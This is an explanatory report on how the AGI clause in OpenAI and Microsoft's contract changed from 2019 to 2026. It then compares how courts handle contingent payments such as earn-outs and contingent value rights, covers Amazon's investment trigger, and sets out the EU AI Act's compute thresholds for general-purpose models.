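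## What happened to the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft?

Unlike the arms negotiators, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that a court could enforce. But they too relied on a term, AGI, that each side could read in its own favour. They rewrote their AGI clause three times between 2019 and 2026, and OpenAI never formally declared that it had reached AGI.

### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

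Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, according to the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence did not cover AGI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", and Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology.

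The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition from the 36-page document: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This repeats the vague wording of OpenAI's Charter, except that it changes "systems" to "a system". That change would have made it harder for OpenAI to count the combined abilities of several models as AGI.

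On the day of the deal, OpenAI described AGI differently to the public. It said an AGI would master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and would master more fields than any one person. A system could do that in mathematics, chemistry and law and still be worse than people at most paid work. Microsoft kept its rights until a system met the definition, so it would have preferred the contract's wording.

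OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI (Associated Press, 2025). The board only had to declare AGI in good faith, according to *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025), a blog's copy of what appears to be a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft could have sued over a declaration, but showing that the board was mistaken would probably not have been enough to win.

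Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that the first agreements gave the company no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Nadella was under oath, and his account matches the Associated Press's report that the terms applied only to technology short of AGI.

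OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and OpenAI's own board was responsible for making the finding. The board had this role because the clause was supposed to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-seeking company, and a nonprofit board seemed suited to that job. OpenAI also had little incentive to use the clause while it needed Microsoft's money. In February 2021, during talks about a second investment, Sam Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

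Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information, a business news site. They also obtained a veto over major decisions at OpenAI's new for-profit company, including changes to its structure. The veto later proved more useful than a better definition of AGI would have been. Microsoft held it because these decisions required approval from investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

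### 2023: "sufficient AGI"

In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. It now had much more to lose from a declaration of AGI, and the companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". According to The Information's account, summarized in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to receive.

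There was a maximum because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. Microsoft's cap was $92 billion at the time. The better-known figure of about $100 billion comes from an earlier report in The Information, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). That figure was the total for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, so the two are compatible.

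Defining intelligence by total profit is odd, but it makes sense as protection for an investor. Under the 2019 wording alone, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off before Microsoft had earned anything. The second test at least required that OpenAI's technology be capable of generating enough profit to pay Microsoft everything it was due.

The board could rely on a forecast before OpenAI had earned the profits. The forecast would depend on assumptions about prices, customers and computing costs, so Microsoft had to approve the method, though the board still made the determination. This protected Microsoft from an overly optimistic forecast, but it also let Microsoft delay a finding of AGI by rejecting methods that would produce one. The published accounts don't explain what would have happened if the companies had failed to agree on a method.

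The threshold also rose over time. In court, Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected the $92 billion return. According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, a footnote provided for increases of 20% a year from 2025. If the first increase applied in 2025, the maximum in any later year would be:

maximum return = $92 billion × 1.2^(year − 2024)

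That gives about $110 billion for 2025, $132 billion for 2026 and $191 billion for 2028. Each year OpenAI waited, it would have had to show its technology could earn more. It was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so even an honest forecast would have had to extend many years ahead.

Reports disagree about how the two tests fit together. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits, which makes the profit figure part of the definition. The report copied on the blog describes sufficient AGI as a higher tier, which the board could declare separately. The second version fits later events better, because Microsoft would have had little reason to spend 2025 trying to remove the clause if OpenAI had needed a $100 billion forecast, and Microsoft's approval of the method, before it could declare AGI at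 all.

### 2025: each side's preferred test

The contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. A demanding reading of the AGI definition postponed the day when OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access. If the bar on development used the same definition, that reading also gave Microsoft more room to build powerful models without breaching the contract. Microsoft was already developing cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's models and had hired Mustafa Suleyman to reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

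Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to declare its own AGI milestone, and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. Such growth depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI and what governments allow, so a system could outperform people at most work for years without meeting this test.

OpenAI's executives discussed a much easier test, in which they would declare AGI based on a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so this would have been hard to reconcile with "most economically valuable work". OpenAI might have argued that such an agent could write software to do the other jobs, but Microsoft could reasonably have asked to see that software working first.

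OpenAI had an unpublished paper defining five levels of general AI, and TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* reports that it caused friction in the company's negotiations with Microsoft. In July 2024, OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale, which The Decoder lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Managers said the company was about to reach the second level. It is unclear whether the paper used the same five levels.

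A scale of levels is awkward for a party that may later want to declare AGI on a particular day, because it implies that general ability arrives gradually, and the contract needed a yes or no. If OpenAI had published the paper, Microsoft could also have quoted it to argue for a later date. The Decoder equates the Charter's definition with level five, for example, so Microsoft could have objected to any declaration made before an AI could run an organization. OpenAI could have replied that most paid work doesn't involve running an organization and that a level-four system might already do such work better than people.

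The companies had to settle because OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit, and Microsoft could veto the change. GeekWire's review of court documents shows that financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and wanted to reduce Microsoft's 20% share of its revenue.

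One possible compromise was to replace "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence". That would have favoured Microsoft because the threshold would be reached later, but the companies would then have had to define superintelligence.

### October 2025: an expert panel

The companies signed a new agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Microsoft's rights no longer all depended on the same event:

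| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products, including those developed after AGI | 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if that came first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including hosting the service through which other companies' software uses the models | "until Artificial General Intelligence" |
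| Compute limits on Microsoft if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | When AGI was declared |

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The compute limits in the last row partly replaced the old ban on doing so, so this one restriction depended on a measurable quantity rather than a capability the companies could dispute. The limits applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology. The companies did not publish the figure, but they set it well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

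A finding of AGI now mattered less to Microsoft, which would keep the models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. But its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the finding, and was worth over $4 billion a year based on 2025 revenue of more than $20 billion. OpenAI still stood to gain from an early finding, which would end those payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. That gave Microsoft a reason to prefer a late one, although a finding would also free it from the compute limits.

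The panel addressed the most obvious fault of the 2019 contract, which was that OpenAI's board judged a question in which OpenAI had a financial interest. The companies published very little about how the panel would work. They did not say who would choose its members, how many there would be, whether they had to be unanimous, or what evidence OpenAI had to give them. Nor did they announce a deadline, a right of appeal, or whether OpenAI could try again after a refusal.

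The announcement did not include a definition of AGI either. The panel might have had to apply the 2019 wording, the profit test or a new definition.

Some of the published terms were ambiguous about timing. The revenue payments were to last until the panel "verifies" AGI, Microsoft's compute limits until AGI was "declared", and Microsoft's exclusive rights "until" AGI. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had confirmed it in September. The revenue payments would have continued until September, but the compute limits would apparently have ended in March. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusive rights also ended in March, or earlier, on the day the system first met the definition. The public summary did not resolve this, though the full agreement may have.

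The companies also agreed to spread the revenue payments over a longer period but did not explain whether a finding of AGI would cancel money that OpenAI already owed.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the published terms gave Microsoft no way to ask for a finding. Microsoft usually benefited from delay, which made the arrangement less one-sided.

OpenAI had some scope to shorten Microsoft's access to a model by classifying it as research rather than a product. Microsoft's rights to research would end at least two years before its rights to products, and research included models "intended for internal deployment or research only". OpenAI could therefore keep a model for internal use, but it would lose the income from selling it. The announcement excluded model weights from research, so it is unclear how long Microsoft could have used the weights of a model that OpenAI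 kept internal.

### February 2026: "unchanged"

Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The payments to Microsoft continued because, under the October agreement, the panel had to verify a declaration of AGI before they could stop.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that day that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). This reassured anyone who feared that Amazon's arrival had altered Microsoft's rights. But the companies still did not publish the definition, and the statement gave outsiders no new way to predict what the panel would decide.

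### April 2026: dates instead of AGI

Two months later, on April 27, the companies dropped the condition. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

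Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended. The Verge (2026) agreed, reporting that no expert panel remained and that nothing in the deal now depended on a declaration of AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to research methods could have ended early if the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not mention these rights, but if The Verge is right that no panel remained, that condition no longer applied.

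The Information later reported that the cap on payments was $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue. Accountants can work out when that happens, and a declaration of AGI before then would not change the revenue payments.

### Why the companies dropped it

OpenAI said the new terms offered "flexibility, certainty" and greater predictability. That statement fits several explanations for the new terms, and neither company has published a fuller account of its reasons.

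The October 2025 renegotiation suggests that the vague definition was not the main problem. The companies were renegotiating much of the partnership and could have written a better definition, but they instead changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Four months later, they reaffirmed the definition. Still, Reuters' column argued that with such an opaque agreement and so much money at stake, a contractual dispute was almost inevitable, and the coding agent and Nadella's growth test show how much the two sides disagreed.

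The clause's vagueness also gave OpenAI some leverage. A threat to declare AGI could worry Microsoft only if nobody could be sure the declaration would fail. This may be why OpenAI refused to give up the clause in mid-2025 even though it badly needed Microsoft's approval to restructure.

A planned sale of shares to the public gave OpenAI another reason to settle its obligations, because investors would have found it hard to value a company when a fifth of its revenue depended on a panel's opinion about AGI. OpenAI had described its close ties with Microsoft as a business risk in a document resembling a prospectus, according to *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). On June 8, six weeks after the April agreement, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported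 that OpenAI had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document US companies file before offering shares to the public. OpenAI had not decided when to sell.

The share sale explains the cap on payments better than it explains the end of the AGI condition. A finding of AGI could only have reduced what OpenAI paid, so the condition could have benefited new shareholders. The investment-data firm PitchBook argues in *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's valuation depends on the $38 billion cap, which the firm expects OpenAI to reach around 2028. PitchBook calculates that without the cap, OpenAI could not cover its spending from its own income before its infrastructure commitments peak. OpenAI could have negotiated a cap and kept the AGI condition if Microsoft had been willing.

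Ordinary bargaining explains more of the history, because the companies changed the clause each time one of them needed something from the other. In 2023 OpenAI needed $10 billion, and the deal included a profit test that protected Microsoft. In 2025 it needed Microsoft's approval and gave up its board's sole power to decide whether it had reached AGI. By 2026 it wanted to sell through other clouds. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, writes that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's February deal with Amazon but took no legal action. In April OpenAI got the right to use other clouds and a cap on its payments to Microsoft. In exchange, Microsoft got payments that would continue even after a declaration of AGI.

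The vague definition probably made the clause easier to trade away. Neither company could be sure whether a panel would ever find in OpenAI's favour, so a fixed date had some appeal to both.

Expectations about AGI had also changed. After the February funding round, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore not making new deals that would end when it arrived. Microsoft had accepted such a deal in 2019, when hardly anyone in the industry thought AGI would arrive.

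## How do courts and other contracts treat payments that depend on an uncertain event?

No court ever ruled on the AGI clause, because OpenAI and Microsoft kept renegotiating it. If one of them had sued, a judge would have used the methods that courts apply to any payment that depends on an uncertain event, such as a regulator's approval of a new drug. Companies often agree to such payments when they buy drug or robot makers, and several have ended up in court over them.

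### How a judge reads a vague term

A judge starts with the ordinary meaning of the contract's words. Delaware, whose law governs many large American business deals, is known for this. Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026) describes the state's courts as "contractarian", meaning they hold companies to the language they signed. If that language has more than one reasonable meaning, the judge also looks at evidence of what the parties intended, including drafts, letters and how people in the trade use the term.

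In Frigaliment v. B.N.S. International Sales, a New York federal case from 1960, a Swiss company ordered chickens from an American exporter and received older birds suitable only for stewing. The company argued that "chicken" meant a young bird. The judge considered the parties' cables, traders' testimony, government regulations and market prices, and found some support for each side. The buyer lost because it had to prove the narrower meaning and failed to do so.

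A judge would find even more meanings for "AGI" than for "chicken", so the burden of proof would matter a great deal. If OpenAI had stopped paying Microsoft because it claimed AGI had arrived, it would probably have had to prove that claim. In that case, if the evidence had been evenly balanced, OpenAI would have had to keep paying.

The 2019 contract left it to OpenAI's board to decide, in good faith, whether AGI had been reached. When a contract gives one side that kind of discretion, a judge mostly examines how that side made its decision. If a director had written in an email that declaring AGI was a way to get rid of Microsoft, the email could have hurt OpenAI's case more than a poor test score.

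American contracts also include an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, even when it isn't written down. Crofton, Croke and Lin (2026), in *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award*, call it a narrow doctrine that lets courts add terms where a gap in the contract threatens what the parties reasonably expected when they signed. Judges can't use it to rescue a company from a bad bargain.

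Courts occasionally refuse to enforce a term because it is too vague. In Varney v. Ditmars (1916), an architect had promised an employee a "fair share" of his profits, and New York's highest court refused to enforce the promise because it could not work out the share. Courts are reluctant to do this, especially when companies have worked under an agreement for years. If a judge had struck out only the AGI condition, Microsoft's rights might have continued without it, so the risk of a court finding the condition too vague fell more on OpenAI than on Microsoft.

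Drafters can prepare for some of these problems. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement for part of its investment in OpenAI, provides that an unenforceable term should be reworked to make it enforceable, as far as the law permits. It also excludes an old rule that courts read ambiguous wording against whoever wrote it, but neither provision helps a judge apply a term that has no meaning.

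### Asking an expert instead

Companies can keep a factual question out of court by agreeing on expert determination, in which a named expert or panel decides it. They often use it for accounts and valuations. An accountant asked to determine a company's profit, for example, can go through the books, apply her own knowledge and give a figure without holding a hearing. An arbitrator works more like a private judge, who hears both sides and decides questions of law as well as fact.

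Courts rarely overturn decisions by arbitrators or experts. American judges can set aside an arbitrator's award for fraud, bias or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, but hardly ever for an ordinary mistake. The protection for an expert's decision comes mainly from the contract. In the English case Jones v Sherwood Computer Services, one side thought accountants had got a sales figure wrong, but the Court of Appeal refused to reopen it because they had answered the question the contract gave them. But if an expert values shares in the wrong company, a court can disregard the result.

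An expert usually has less authority than an arbitrator to decide what a contract means. In Penton v. Informa (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that an accounting firm was an expert and so lacked an arbitrator's general power to decide legal questions.

An AGI clause raises both kinds of question. An expert could test whether a system does accounting better than accountants, but the meaning of "most economically valuable work" is a matter of interpretation. The losing side could take that question to court unless the contract clearly gave it to the expert too. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 might have faced this problem.

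### Earn-outs and the promise to try

An earn-out is part of a company's sale price that the buyer pays only if the business later reaches agreed milestones. It helps when the seller is more optimistic than the buyer. But after the sale, the buyer runs the business and saves money if it misses the milestones, so sellers usually ask the buyer to promise to make an effort to reach them.

Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in April 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash. According to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026), the company agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if two robots, iPlatform and Monarch, reached certain milestones. Most of these required clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Johnson & Johnson promised "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract measured by how the company usually treated its own priority devices.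 The robots reached none of the milestones.

Auris's former shareholders sued. As Thompson Coburn (2024) recounts, the trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson's efforts had benefited another of its surgical robots "at iPlatform's expense". The judge also found that the company had cut back parts of the Monarch programme without breaking the promise.

The court awarded more than $1 billion. It could not know which milestones the robots would have reached with proper effort, so, Quinn Emanuel explains, it weighted the lost payments by the probabilities the parties had estimated at the time of the merger. A $100 million milestone with an estimated 70% chance would be worth $70 million in damages. Under this method, OpenAI might have recovered little if Microsoft had wrongly blocked a finding of AGI, because a probability estimated in 2019 might have been close to zero.

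Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court reduced the award in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The first iPlatform milestone required 510(k) clearance, which the FDA gives to devices similar to ones already on sale. The FDA later required a different procedure. The trial judge had used the implied covenant to make Johnson & Johnson pursue the new procedure, but the Supreme Court held that the covenant did not require this. About $300 million of the award depended on that milestone, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*.

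The Supreme Court upheld most of the rest, including a finding that Johnson & Johnson had used fraud to get Auris to agree to the deal. Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

The reversal is a warning to anyone who ties a payment to a named AI benchmark. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) advises drafters to consider that a regulator might eliminate, replace or modify the approval they name. Benchmark publishers replace their tests much more often than the FDA changes its procedures.

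A second Delaware case concerned Alexion, a drug company that bought the smaller firm Syntimmune in 2018. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the price was $400 million upfront and $800 million spread over eight milestones in developing an antibody drug. The first milestone, worth $130 million, was a successful Phase 1 clinical study, as defined in the contract. Alexion also had to use commercially reasonable efforts for seven years, but it stopped developing the drug.

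Alexion's contract set a different standard of effort from Johnson & Johnson's. Troutman's *Chancery Addresses "Commercially Reasonable Efforts" Clauses* (2024) distinguishes "inward-facing" clauses, which compare a buyer with its own usual practice, from "outward-facing" ones, which compare it with other companies. Alexion's clause was outward-facing, so it had to do what a similar biotechnology company would have done in its position. According to Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* (2025), this meant Alexion could not give the drug a lower priority for its own reasons.

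In September 2024 the court held that Alexion owed the $130 million and had broken its promise by ending development. In June 2025 it set the damages for the broken promise at more than $180 million. An outward-facing clause works for drugs because many companies develop them, but only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and they disagree about how to do it. A judge would therefore struggle to say what a typical company would do.

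### Thirty-six days and $6.4 billion

When the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders contingent value rights as part of the price, which are securities that pay out only if a stated event happens by a stated date. Zawya reports that each right would pay $9, for a total of $6.4 billion, if the FDA approved three drugs by their deadlines. Bristol Myers had promised "diligent efforts" to obtain the approvals.

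The FDA approved one of the drugs, a cancer treatment called liso-cel, in February 2021, 36 days late. The holders received nothing, even though all three drugs reached the market.

Investors accused Bristol Myers of causing the delay. Cohen Milstein's *Corrected Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleges that the company filed a deficient section on manufacturing, failed to prepare its plants for inspection and responded inadequately to the problems the FDA found. It also disputes that the COVID-19 pandemic caused the delay. Each alleged failure could be an ordinary mistake, which makes deliberate delay hard to prove.

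In March 2023, a judge dismissed that class action, which alleged misleading statements to investors. UMB Bank, acting for the holders, had separately sued over the missed payment. According to Claims Journal (2024), the same court dismissed that suit after three years because the holders had never properly appointed the bank as their trustee. The bank sued again. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the judge allowed the bank to pursue a claim that Bristol Myers had breached the implied covenant by removing the rights from the stock exchange. More than four years after the deadline, no court had decided whether the company deliberately delayed the drug.

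This dispute arose because a single day could be worth $6.4 billion. The deadline was clear, so better wording would not have prevented it. If each right had instead lost 1% of its value for every day of delay, the holders would still have received 64% of the money, about $4.1 billion, and Bristol Myers would have saved $64 million for each day it delayed. That would have left it with a much weaker motive for delay.

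### Paying on an instrument reading

Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest, but lose some or all of their money to the issuer if a specified disaster happens, such as a hurricane. These bonds avoid arguments about whether a party tried hard enough to bring about the event, because nobody can cause a hurricane. Many pay according to the insurer's actual losses. Assessing those losses can take years, and investors have to trust the insurer to pay claims carefully even though the bond will cover the cost.

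Some issuers, particularly governments that need money quickly after a disaster, therefore tie payment to instrument readings. A bond may pay if an earthquake exceeds a set magnitude, or if the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane falls below a set level within a mapped area. An independent agency publishes the reading, so the payment can follow within weeks.

The reading may not reflect the actual loss, a problem known as basis risk. In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond to protect Jamaica against hurricanes. Hurricane Beryl damaged the island that July, but the air pressure did not fall far enough to trigger a payment. In October 2025 the much stronger Hurricane Melissa triggered the full payment. Basis risk is one reason many insurers still prefer bonds that pay according to their actual losses, even though those bonds pay more slowly.

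A benchmark score in an AGI clause would work like the pressure reading and carry the same risk. It would also be easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to do well on a test, while the parties to a catastrophe bond can't change a hurricane's pressure.

### Musk asks a court to find AGI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in a California state court in February 2024 and asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint relied partly on a paper by Microsoft researchers that described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of an AGI system. He withdrew the suit that June and brought a new one in federal court in August.

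By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a charity. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and could decide both questions without defining AGI. Drew wrote in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that the concept was ever-present but "eluded direct discussion". According to SecurityWeek, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. His testimony didn't require anyone to decide whether a company had already developed it.

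The nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

Musk would probably have lost his claim about GPT-4 anyway, because the model fell far short of the definition in OpenAI's Charter. He was also not a party to Microsoft's licence, and courts usually let only the parties to a contract, or those it was meant to benefit, enforce it. Amazon's letter agreement with OpenAI rules out any enforcement by outsiders.

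### How Amazon's money was released

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from during the negotiations that the other $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone.

The signed letter gave Amazon the right to buy the remaining shares at any time "in its sole discretion". Amazon would have to buy them if either of two events occurred. One was a planned share listing, but Amazon would not have to pay until OpenAI had publicly filed its registration document. A confidential filing was not enough. The other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon, and Amazon had five more to pay. The companies blacked out the definition of this event in the published copy.

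Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that the hidden event was AGI. GeekWire took Sam Altman's remark about avoiding new deals that end with AGI as evidence against this, but AGI would have triggered Amazon's payment rather than ended it.

If AGI was the trigger, OpenAI had $35 billion to gain from declaring it early. The published text doesn't name anyone independent to decide whether the event had happened, though the hidden definition may. A dispute would have gone to the Delaware Court of Chancery, without a jury.

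Neither event triggered the payments. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon gave no reason in its July 31 filing. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon chose to pay after an April agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to sell through Amazon's cloud. The investment gave Amazon about 5% of OpenAI.

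### Which devices would have helped an AGI clause

A promise of effort would have done little for OpenAI and Microsoft, because OpenAI controlled the work and stood to gain from its success. Johnson & Johnson and Alexion also controlled the work, but they saved money when it failed. Microsoft's main risk was that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Expert determination addresses that risk if the contract also specifies what the expert should measure.

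OpenAI needed protection too, because under the 2023 terms Microsoft could reject the method for forecasting profits. The contract could have barred Microsoft from rejecting a method unreasonably and let an expert choose one if the companies disagreed.

Reducing the payments gradually would probably have helped more than either. If Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue had fallen in several steps as OpenAI's systems passed successive tests, a disputed or wrong result on one test would have affected only part of the money. The companies would still have had to agree on the tests.

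An end date is the simplest of these devices. Amazon's obligation would have expired on December 31, 2028, even if nobody could agree whether the hidden event had happened. An end date in an AGI clause would limit how long the parties could argue about whether AGI had arrived, though it wouldn't settle the question.

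## Which AI models do present laws cover?

Amazon and OpenAI could redact the definition that would trigger Amazon's payment because only they had to apply it. A legislature has to publish its definition, since every developer needs to know whether the law covers its models. None of the main AI laws uses AGI as its test. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all rely on training compute, but with different thresholds and conditions.

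### The EU's definition of "general-purpose"

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a model's provider, roughly the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of software (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

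This is a standard, and a developer could argue at length about what "significant" means. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, therefore added a numerical indicator in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the size the Act's preamble associates with generality.

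The figure was 10^22 in an earlier draft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

Whether a model is above the line depends on how much data it trained on as well as how many parameters it has. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but is below the line, because it trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another is above the line with only 600 million parameters, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

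If the indicator and the definition lead to different results, the definition applies. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

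A provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Openly released models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two. To qualify for this exemption, the provider must publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, modify and share the model for free. A model does not qualify if its licence requires special permission above a certain number of users.

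The Commission also counts a model as "placed on the market" if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells or that affects people's rights. A model that a developer uses only for its own research is probably not covered.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act places heavier duties on providers of a second category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of openly released models are not exempt from these duties.

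A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can rebut this presumption.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies reserve their chips well before they train a large model, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, might use almost 1.2 × 10^25.

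The total includes the compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and for generating private training data, even data that the developer later throws away. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. All of a provider's later work on a model counts towards the same total, so the provider can't restart the count by renaming an updated version.

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption must send its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. It can offer benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of complying with the duties. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify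 the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The test compares a model with the most advanced models, so the capability needed to meet it rises over time. In late 2026, a provider that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model could argue that the model is far less capable than the most advanced ones. That argument would have been weak in 2023, when legislators agreed on the compute threshold.

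The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the model's size and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

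Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not promised one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

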